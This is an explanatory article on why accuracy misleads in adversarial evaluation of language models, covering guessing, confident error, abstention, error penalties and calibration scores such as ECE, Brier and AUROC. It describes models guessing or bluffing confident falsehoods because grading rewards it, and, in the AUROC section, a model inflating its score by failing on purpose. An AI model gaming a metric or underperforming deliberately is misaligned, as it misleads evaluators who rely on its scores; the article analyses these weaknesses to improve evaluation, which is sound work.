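# Why accuracy alone misleads in adversarial evaluation: guessing, confident error and the scores that separate them

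## What an accuracy score counts, and what makes a test adversarial

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a system answers correctly. It is usually the main figure reported for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and they answer questions by making the same kind of prediction. Researchers run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, then count the answers that match the key and publish the percentage.

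An adversarial test consists of items that someone chose, wrote or altered so that models fail on them. A model may score zero on most of these items. Accuracy gives the same zero to a wrong guess, a false answer stated with great confidence and a decision not to answer, even though these are very different failures for anyone relying on the model.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to a question with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, which give no answer (for example, "I don't know"). Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so errors and abstentions both count as zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same definition and add that most leaderboards grade an abstention as incorrect,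 which makes guessing the better policy for a model that does not know the answer.

Attempted accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model chose to answer. A model that is asked 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 300 right has an accuracy of 30% and an attempted accuracy of 75%. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) recommend tracking both, because a model that refuses every question it is unsure about can avoid all errors but has little practical use.

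Neither figure separates knowledge from luck. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions with two candidate answers and tested separately for the two facts behind each question. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, at a low reasoning setting, chose the right candidate 1,836 times, but it had both facts right in only 62% of those cases and neither right in 30 cases. Some of the remaining correct answers probably came from shortcuts that happened to give the right answer, and accuracy counts them the same as any other correct answer.

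### Three models with the same score

Suppose three models each score 25% on a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. A model "knows" an answer here if it reliably picks the right option however the question is phrased.

| Model | What it does | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Confidence it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knows nothing and guesses every item | 250 | 750 | 0 | 25% on every answer |
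| B | Knows 250 answers and is wrong on the rest | 250 | 750 | 0 | 95% on every answer |
| C | Knows 250 answers and abstains on the rest | 250 | 0 | 750 | None given |

Model A answers every question and gives each answer a low confidence score, which correctly indicates that the answer is probably wrong. The answers are worthless, but a user who reads the score will not act on them, and one who asks the same question again will often get a different option. These answers are ignorant guesses, which means the model lacks the knowledge to support them and its confidence in them is near chance.

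Model B is the dangerous one. It also answers every question, but it reports near certainty each time, and 750 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. These are confident errors, wrong answers to which the model assigns high confidence. The user can't tell them apart from the 250 correct answers, so they must check every answer elsewhere or accept many errors.

Users of Model C would complain that it seldom helps. It responds "I don't know" to three questions in four, so they have to look elsewhere. But when it does give an answer, they can act on it.

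### Four ways to make a test adversarial

Some test builders use models to select the questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, this way and describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went to human review only if the models failed to answer it correctly or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. The organisers acknowledge that scores on the finished test are low partly because of this design.

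A person can also write an item to exploit a model's habits. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three closed doors, the host opens another, and the contestant does best to switch. A writer might make the doors transparent, so that the contestant can see the prize behind the door they chose, and leave the rest of the wording alone. A model trained on many copies of the original may still recommend switching. Prize money encourages people to write such items. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so its contributors were writing questions to make models fail, as well as filtering out questions the models answered correctly.

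Questions can also mislead by resting on a false premise. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic example from psychology, the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Questions about things that do not exist work similarly. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that separates several causes of error, includes invented entities to test whether models recognise what they cannot know. The answer key for such items has to credit a response that rejects the question, which a simple count of abstentions would misclassify.

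The remaining method keeps the question the same and changes what surrounds it. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), researchers shuffled the contents of the answer options in a widely used multiple-choice benchmark without changing the meaning. Every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. A test can also alter an image's pixels slightly. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the change was about as visible as cropping two pixels and resizing. A test can also change the material that a model searches. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) compares models in a standard and an adversarial version of an artificial internet. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, answered 65.1% of queries correctly in the standard version and 18.2% in the adversarial one, and its predecessor o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%.

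Altered inputs are useful evidence because the unaltered version serves as a control. GPT-5 could evidently handle many of the queries that it got wrong once they were altered, so inability alone does not explain its loss of 47 points. A filtered test such as Humanity's Last Exam has no such control. A model may fail a question there because it is too hard or because something in it draws the model to a particular wrong answer, and the filter admits both kinds of question.

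Calling a test adversarial also doesn't show how confident a model was in its wrong answers. POPE, a benchmark for models that read images, asks whether a given object is in a picture. In its adversarial portion, half of the questions name an object that is there, and half name an absent object that often appears with the ones shown. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), the model tested answered 2,490 of the portion's 3,000 questions correctly. It was least confident on the ones it got wrong, although such plausible absent objects might be expected to produce confident mistakes.

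### Chance level, and scores below it

Chance level is the average score that pure guessing would produce. With one right answer among *k* options it is 1/*k*, or 25% for the four-option test above. A guesser may get a single question right but is unlikely to do so every time the question is repeated. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the probability of guessing a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten at about one in ten million.

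Chance level depends on the format as much as on the number of options. The malware questions in *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark for computer-security work, have nine options, of which several may be correct, and only the exact set earns the point. Suppose a guesser first picks at random how many options to tick and then picks that many at random. If *K* options are correct, its probability of success is

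1/9 × 1/C(9, *K*),

where C(9, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* options out of nine. That is one in 81 when a single option is correct and one in 324 when two are. Over the whole test this guesser would score about 0.63%. One that always ticks a single option would reach about 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have just one correct answer. An accuracy of 10% would be well above chance on this benchmark and far below it on a four-option test.

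A score at chance is compatible with guessing. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, when a model had neither of the two relevant facts, it chose the wrong candidate between 36% and 56% of the time, depending on the model and setting. This is roughly the 50% expected from random guessing, although the groups were small (16 to 51 cases each).

A 25% score is compatible with guessing but doesn't prove it. Model B also scores 25%, and it never guesses. Its total matches chance level because it knows the answers to 250 questions and is convinced of a wrong answer on the other 750. A guesser would have got about 188 of those 750 right, while Model B got none.

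A score below chance supports a firmer inference. A guesser on the 1,000-question test will usually score within about 30 points of 250. A score of 150 is more than seven standard deviations below that average, too far to be bad luck, so something must be drawing the model towards wrong options. A person who knew nothing could even use the model's answers to beat chance. Crossing out its choice each time and guessing among the other three would score about 28%.

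This reasoning applies only to answers from a fresh run, not to those used to select the questions. If a benchmark keeps only the questions that certain models missed, those models score zero on the attempts used for filtering, whatever the cause of their errors. Five pure guessers would all miss a five-option question about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so this filter also keeps questions that don't draw models toward a wrong answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports scores above zero when models were evaluated on the finished set, and attributes them partly to inconsistent guessing. On open-ended questions, accuracy can't reveal a systematic pull toward wrong answers, because chance level is so close to zero that no score can fall visibly below it. OpenAI gives the example of a model guessing a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right.

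A systematic pull toward certain answers can be unrelated to the subject of the question. *ABCD* (2026) reports a test made of nonsense questions, on which knowledge cannot help and an unbiased model should score 25%. The researchers moved the designated right answer between positions and had the models write their answers out in full. Six of thirteen models averaged close to chance, but several others, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, did not come close to it under any arrangement. Biases related to position or format must explain the difference.

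### What "confidence" and "hallucination" refer to

Confidence generally means a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but researchers use the word for at least three things. One is the model's internal probability, which they read from the numbers the model computes for each possible next piece of text, or estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes up. Another is the figure a model writes when asked for one, as in the evaluation of Humanity's Last Exam, where the prompt called for a figure from 0% to 100% with every answer. A third is tone, such as the difference between "It was 1987" and "It may have been 1987". Yona and colleagues call the internal kind intrinsic uncertainty and the other two linguistic uncertainty.

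A model's internal probabilities, its wording and its self-reported confidence can disagree about a single answer. A model might give four options internal probabilities of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, state the first as fact and, when asked, report 90% confidence. Judged by the internal probabilities, the answer is an ignorant guess, but it looks certain to the reader. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that self-reported confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. Calibration is the separate question of whether any of these numbers matches the model's actual success rate.

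Much of the disagreement over the word "hallucination" comes from this gap between internal state and wording. In its broad use, the word covers any plausible false statement. OpenAI's article equates the error rate with the rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, but count every incorrect response in their experiment as one. They call their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining responses deliberately simple, and would like evaluations to deal with wording such as "I would guess" as well. Wu and colleagues go further and define the hallucination rate as 100 minus the score, which counts even "I don't know" as a hallucination when the question has a factual answer.

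In the narrow sense of "hallucination", only confident errors count. Yona and colleagues hold that an error with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis offered for consideration. Kim and colleagues want a separate category for expressed uncertainty, and their survey suggests that researchers support this distinction more often than they apply it. Of 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, 23 said that the field should distinguish expressed uncertainty from hallucination, but only four said that their own work had done so. In a wider audit of papers from five major conferences, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

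Even the narrow use of "hallucination" can include guesses, because Kim and colleagues call a response confident whenever it expresses no doubt. While Model A attaches "25%" to each answer, its errors are not hallucinations by this definition. If the same guesses were printed as plain statements without the number, all 750 errors would become hallucinations, although nothing inside the model would have changed. Researchers who look at internal probability instead would still class them as guesses and would reserve "confident hallucination" for errors like Model B's.

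Some authors prefer the term "confabulation", but its meaning varies too. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that are given without sufficient knowledge and are arbitrary or change from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that are made without any expression of doubt and that no rewording of the question corrects, so a false answer that a model repeats every time would also count.

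## Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Accuracy gives both errors and abstentions a score of zero, so a model that doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point. The formal case against using accuracy alone starts from this fact, which applies equally to people sitting exams.

### A guess costs nothing

Let *p* be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right. If the model gives that answer, its expected score, meaning its average over many such questions, is

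*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

A model that abstains scores 0, the same as one that answers wrongly. Answering is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang prove a general version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They assume that the grader gives every response 1 or 0, gives all abstentions 0, and accepts at least one of a finite number of plausible answers. However unsure a model is about which answer the grader will accept, the probabilities it assigns to the candidates must add up to at least 1, so at least one candidate has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. OpenAI points out that it also covers models that search the web, since guessing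 still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

If Model C from the previous section guessed at random on the 750 four-option questions it left unanswered, it would answer about 188 correctly, and its accuracy would rise from 25% to about 44%. It would also make about 562 errors, up from none. This less reliable version would rank far above the original on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy.

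Lucky guesses make up more of the score as a test gets harder. A model that knows 90% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will average 92.5%, with 2.5 points coming from luck. One that knows 10% will average 32.5%, with 22.5 points coming from luck. Selecting or writing questions to defeat models moves those models towards the second case. Tempting wrong options can reduce the number of lucky guesses, but under plain accuracy a wrong answer still scores no lower than an abstention.

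### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine grade responses as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice science test GPQA, the mathematics test Omni-MATH, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and the result is checked by running tests. On SWE-bench, a faulty repair earns the same zero as a message saying that the model could not find the fault.

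The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, bluffing may score higher than admitting ignorance. The instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, which could easily include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which makes a bluff more likely to earn credit.

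Ten hand-picked benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The survey also covers only what these leaderboards feature. HELM, a large collection of tests behind one of them, includes a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the right answer. In one question from that test, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. Still, the ten benchmarks are not obscure, since Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model of mid-2025, gave results for several of them.

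It is harder to show that grading changes how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so they are unlikely to adopt a method that prevents errors but lowers accuracy. Their survey shows how the benchmarks award points, but it does not measure this effect. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can evidently resist this incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and accuracy gives no credit for declining.

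### Charging for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The expected score from answering is now

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Answering pays only if this is above zero, which means that *p* must exceed (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and so the rule is to answer only if

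*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

A grader can get the same result by giving *t* points for "I don't know", where *t* is between 0 and 1, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if *p* exceeds *t*, which is the same rule when *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The two scoring systems differ only in where zero lies and how large a point is. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns 1, *t* and 0 into 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which equals −*L*. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

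| Penalty *L* | Answer only if *p* exceeds | Expected score of a blind guess among four options | Expected score of a guess between two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −4.00 |

With four options, a penalty of 1/3 for each wrong answer makes blind guessing worth zero on average, because one right answer in four offsets three wrong ones. For *k* options, the penalty that does this is 1/(*k* − 1). Guessing with a little knowledge still gains points on average. A model that can rule out one of the four options has a one-in-three chance of being right, so at *L* = 1/3 its guess is worth 0.11 points on average.

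With *L* = 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, often called the net score. Per 100 questions, Model A, the guesser, and Model B, the confident one, each get 25 right and 75 wrong, and so score −50. Model C, which abstains when it doesn't know the answer, scores +25. The penalty shows that Model C is more reliable, but no choice of *L* can separate A from B, because the formula uses only the number of right and wrong answers.

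The difference in confidence between A and B would affect their scores if they were told the penalty in advance and answered only when their confidence justified the risk. Model A assigns each of its answers a 25% chance of being right, so with a penalty of 1 it would abstain on every question and score 0. Model B assigns each answer a 95% chance, so it would keep answering until the penalty rose above 19. A penalty can therefore discourage low-confidence guesses, but it does little to prevent confident errors, including those that a well-made adversarial question can provoke.

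### Chow's rule and negative marking

The threshold rule is much older than language models. The engineer C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and the relation between error and rejection rates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the principle as abstaining when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

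If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of *c*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, and the machine should answer only when *p* is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and a rejection loss of 0.2. The machine then names a class only if its probability is above 0.8, which corresponds to an error penalty of 4 in the scoring used here. Whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision, so anyone building such a machine needs to know only which side of the threshold each case falls on. For the same reason, a penalty alone is a poor measure of confidence. Two wrong answers receive the same penalty even if the machine was barely over the threshold on one and almost certain of the other.

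Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls "impossible in practice". A classifier will answer too often if it overestimates its chance of being right, and will reject cases it could have got right if it underestimates that chance.

Examiners have used the same idea, usually called negative marking. OpenAI lists the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE and the mathematics competitions of the Mathematical Association of America as examples. The American SAT, AP and GRE tests also used to penalise wrong answers. The instructions on such exams explain the marking, so candidates can often tell how sure they need to be before a guess is worthwhile.

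A common objection to negative marking is that it measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Two students might each narrow 40 four-option questions down to two candidates. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, guessing between the two gains a third of a point per question on average. A bold student who answers all 40 can expect to gain about 13 points, while a cautious one who leaves them blank gains none, although both know the same things. With no penalty, both should answer everything, and each would expect to get 20 right.

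The objection also applies to language models, because training can make one model abstain more readily than another. A penalised score combines a model's tendency to abstain with its knowledge. That combination may be what someone choosing a model to rely on needs, since both affect users, but it distorts comparisons of knowledge alone. Publishing the numbers of right answers, errors and abstentions lets readers examine knowledge and the tendency to abstain separately.

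### No single penalty suits every use

The choice of the penalty *L* can also determine which model scores higher. Suppose that on 100 questions Model D gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while Model E gets 40 right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 55. With no penalty, D leads by 60 to 40. With a penalty of 1, E leads by 35 to 20. The order changes at a penalty of 4/7, or about 0.57, and the results alone don't determine whether the penalty should be above or below that value.

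The penalty for an error should depend on the harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. Even errors on the same subject can differ in harm, since overstating a lift's capacity is worse than understating it. Under the net score, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, a threshold that is too strict for some questions and far too lax for others. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty greater than zero satisfies that ranking.

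*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an older method that limits how often a classifier may abstain and then looks for the best performance within that limit. Users choose an acceptable abstention rate instead of a penalty, which may be easier for an organisation that knows how many cases its staff can check by hand.

For language models, the proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. The evaluator then doesn't have to find a single correct penalty and can test each model at several. OpenAI argues that this makes grading objective even if the chosen confidence thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and that one model could then be the best at all of them. If the threshold is hidden, a model must trade accuracy against errors without knowing the penalty, and in general no model will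 be best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of the time.

Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated scoring is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question. This is a substantial limitation of tests that state one. A model might follow "answer only if you are 90% sure" very well in a test and still, in ordinary use, answer a question about a medicine dose as readily as one about a film. They suggest that tests with unstated penalties, set to fit the context, could measure whether a model accounts for the seriousness of an error without being told, but add that assessing different harms is difficult. An open rubric avoids that difficulty because it tests only whether the model follows a threshold that someone else has chosen.

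### Where the guesses come from

Grading can encourage a model to guess, but it doesn't explain why the model has a plausible false answer to give. Kalai and colleagues trace this to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. They argue that the resulting base model, which further training turns into an assistant, would produce errors even if every statement in its training text were true.

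"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two tasks: producing valid statements and telling valid statements from invalid ones. A language model can be used for the second task by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that when half of the statements to be sorted are valid and half are random errors, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. For spelling, where the patterns are regular, sorting is easy and the bound is low. For the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the other 364, so the model can sort no better than chance.

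We can estimate how many such facts there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday was not in the text at all. A base model can memorise the birthdays it saw once, but it gets the unseen ones wrong.

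For facts of this kind the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often training text and the model's own output exceed a certain level of probability under the model.

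For birthdays with *s* = 20%, *E* = 364 and no miscalibration, a billion training examples give a bound close to 19%, because the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point. With a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, and the bound falls to about 8%. The simple statement that the error rate is at least the once-seen share therefore holds only approximately, and only for very large amounts of data. The approximation is good there, as Kalai and colleagues show by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate is almost as low as the bound allows.

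The result depends on strong assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's, and each question must have one right answer chosen at random from its possible answers. Training questions and later questions must come from the same source, a condition that someone writing adversarial questions would deliberately break. The model must also be roughly calibrated. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining tends to ensure this, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Including "I don't know" in the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated base model abstains about as often as such answers appear in the text and guesses on the rest.

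The bound leaves many errors unexplained. Books and articles tend to be mentioned several times in training text, so few references should count as once-seen, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how a neural network stores such information. They also report that later empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between hallucination, once-seen facts and calibration.

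Further training can change a model's calibration and teach it to abstain, so the bound gives no definite minimum error rate for a model after that training. OpenAI describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. Errors are therefore not mathematically inevitable in assistants on sale today, and the theorem cannot predict how many they will make.

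The theorem also does not explain errors like Model B's. When the calibrated model that nearly reaches the bound has not seen a fact, it gives every possible answer equal probability. For an unseen birthday, each date gets a very small probability, and the model writes one down. The sentence may sound certain, but by the model's own probabilities it is a guess.

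## Scores built on confidence, and what each one misses

No error penalty can separate Model A from Model B, so a score that separates them has to use their reported confidence, which is 25% on every answer for A and 95% for B. The usual options are the expected calibration error, the Brier score, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve. All four can be computed from either stated confidence or internal probabilities.

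### Expected calibration error

If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accᵦ − confᵦ|.

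Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, accᵦ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confᵦ is their average confidence. Zero is a perfect score.

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.25, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers also fall into one bin, but their average confidence is 0.95 and their accuracy is 0.25, so its ECE is 0.70.

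A common variant squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √[Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × (accᵦ − confᵦ)²].

This root-mean-square version gives more weight to large gaps. If half of a model's answers are in a bin with no gap and half are in a bin with a gap of 0.40, the ECE is 0.20 and the RMS error is 0.28. The two versions agree for A and B because each model uses only one bin.

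Model A is perfectly calibrated even though it only guesses. Any model can match Model A's ECE by estimating its own overall accuracy on a type of question and reporting that figure as its confidence in every answer. If Model B's developer replaced every "95%" with "25%", the model's ECE would fall from 0.70 to 0, but the same 750 answers would still be wrong.

OpenAI's comment on the calibration figures for Humanity's Last Exam describes two hypothetical models that always report 0% confidence. The one that is always wrong has no calibration error, while the one that is always right has the maximum error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

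In the narrow sense of "hallucination", the always-wrong model never hallucinates either, and a calibration error of zero seems fair. OpenAI argues that it may be better to withhold such responses, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. The always-right model is a problem for ECE under any definition, because ECE uses the size of each gap but ignores its direction, and so penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence. Publishing average confidence minus accuracy alongside the ECE would show the difference, since this is +70 points for Model B and −100 points for the always-right model.

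The choice of bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 62% confidence, of which 78 are right, and another 100 with 78% confidence, of which 62 are right. If one bin runs from 60% to 80%, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, and the ECE is 0. If the evaluator splits that bin at 70%, the ECE becomes 0.16.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the average of (*c* − *z*)² over all answers, where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the calculation needs no bins.

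Model A's penalty is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 for each right answer and 0.25² = 0.0625 for each wrong one. Model B's penalty is only 0.0025 for a right answer but 0.9025 for a wrong one. With a quarter of each model's answers right, the average penalty is 0.1875 for Model A and 0.6775 for Model B.

The Brier score is a proper score, which means that honest confidence is the best report. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *c*, the expected cost is

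*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The model's reported confidence *c* affects only the last term, which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. For Model B that term is (0.95 − 0.25)² = 0.49, which is the difference between its score and Model A's. Some natural-looking alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference between *c* and *z*, a model with a 25% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.375 for reporting 25% and only 0.25 for reporting 0%, so it would score better by understating its chance of being right.

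The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), misleads an evaluator who reads the score as a measure of quality. It has the same value at 25% as at 75%, so a model that gets 750 questions right and reports 75% on each answer scores 0.1875, the same as Model A. If a test is so hard that a model gets only 1% right, the model can report 1% every time and score 0.0099, which is nearly perfect. An adversarial test that pushes accuracy towards zero therefore makes a good Brier score easy to get for any model that reports low confidence throughout.

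This form of the Brier score also rewards honesty only in the confidence figure. A model that deliberately gives a false answer with 0% confidence receives no penalty. Brier's original version prevents this by scoring the probability of every possible outcome. On a four-option question, adding up the squared differences for all four options gives Model A 0.75, while the model that is right 75% of the time averages about 0.42 if it spreads its remaining probability evenly. The evaluator then needs a probability for each option, but an open-ended question has no fixed list of options.

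### Calibration and discrimination

Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. It lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Cognitive scientists who study how well people judge their own knowledge call this ability resolution, and some consider it more informative than calibration.

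The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*c* of right > *c* of wrong) + ½ P(*c* of right = *c* of wrong).

A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance. Models A and B both score 0.5 because each gives all its answers the same confidence, so every pair is a tie.

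A more realistic Model F uses three levels of confidence on 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 210 |

Model F gets 630 questions right and 370 wrong, and is perfectly calibrated. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 630 × 370 = 233,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 156,600 of them, and 54,900 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.79. If the model gave every answer 63% confidence, its overall accuracy, its ECE would still be 0, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

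The Brier score would register this change, rising from 0.171 to 0.233, because it combines calibration and discrimination. When answers with the same confidence share a bin, it equals

Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*)(confᵦ − accᵦ)² + *a*(1 − *a*) − Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*)(accᵦ − *a*)²,

where *a* is overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration, and the last measures how far the bins differ in accuracy. For Model F the three parts are 0, 0.233 and 0.062. The single total conceals how it arose: F's 0.171 is only slightly better than A's 0.1875, although F answers far more questions correctly and can indicate which answers are doubtful.

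AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it uses only the order of the confidence figures. A model that reports 99% confidence on its right answers and 98% on its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, but if three-quarters of its answers are wrong, its ECE is about 0.73. Developers can often repair such a model by rescaling its confidence after training. Rescaling that preserves the order cannot improve the AUROC, so poor discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration.

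A model can also inflate its AUROC by failing on purpose. Suppose Model A answers 500 of its 1,000 questions with nonsense, at 0% confidence, and guesses the other 500 as before. Its accuracy falls from 25% to 12.5%, but its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.79, the same as Model F's. Its ECE stays at 0 and its Brier score halves to 0.094. If a model gets every question on a test wrong, AUROC is undefined, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

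Even when AUROC is measured fairly, it is hard to translate into practical terms. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. The exact percentages depend on how the simulation spreads confidence over right and wrong answers, but they show that a model with a respectable AUROC can still have to withhold many right answers to keep its error rate low.

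### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows this cost directly. The evaluator keeps only the answers whose confidence is at least some threshold *τ* and treats the rest as abstentions. Coverage is the share of questions that still have an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(*τ*) = *n*(*τ*)/*N*, risk(*τ*) = wrong(*τ*)/*n*(*τ*),

where *n*(*τ*) is the number of answers kept and wrong(*τ*) is the number of those that are wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the curve.

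If Model F gives only its 90% answers, its coverage is 40% and its risk is 10%. Adding the 60% answers raises coverage to 70% and risk to about 23%, and answering everything raises risk to 37%. A user who will tolerate one wrong answer in ten can get 360 right answers from Model F, but has to give up the other 270 it would get right by answering everything.

The curve also connects confidence to the error penalty *L*. The penalised score per question at any point is

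coverage × [1 − (1 + *L*) × risk].

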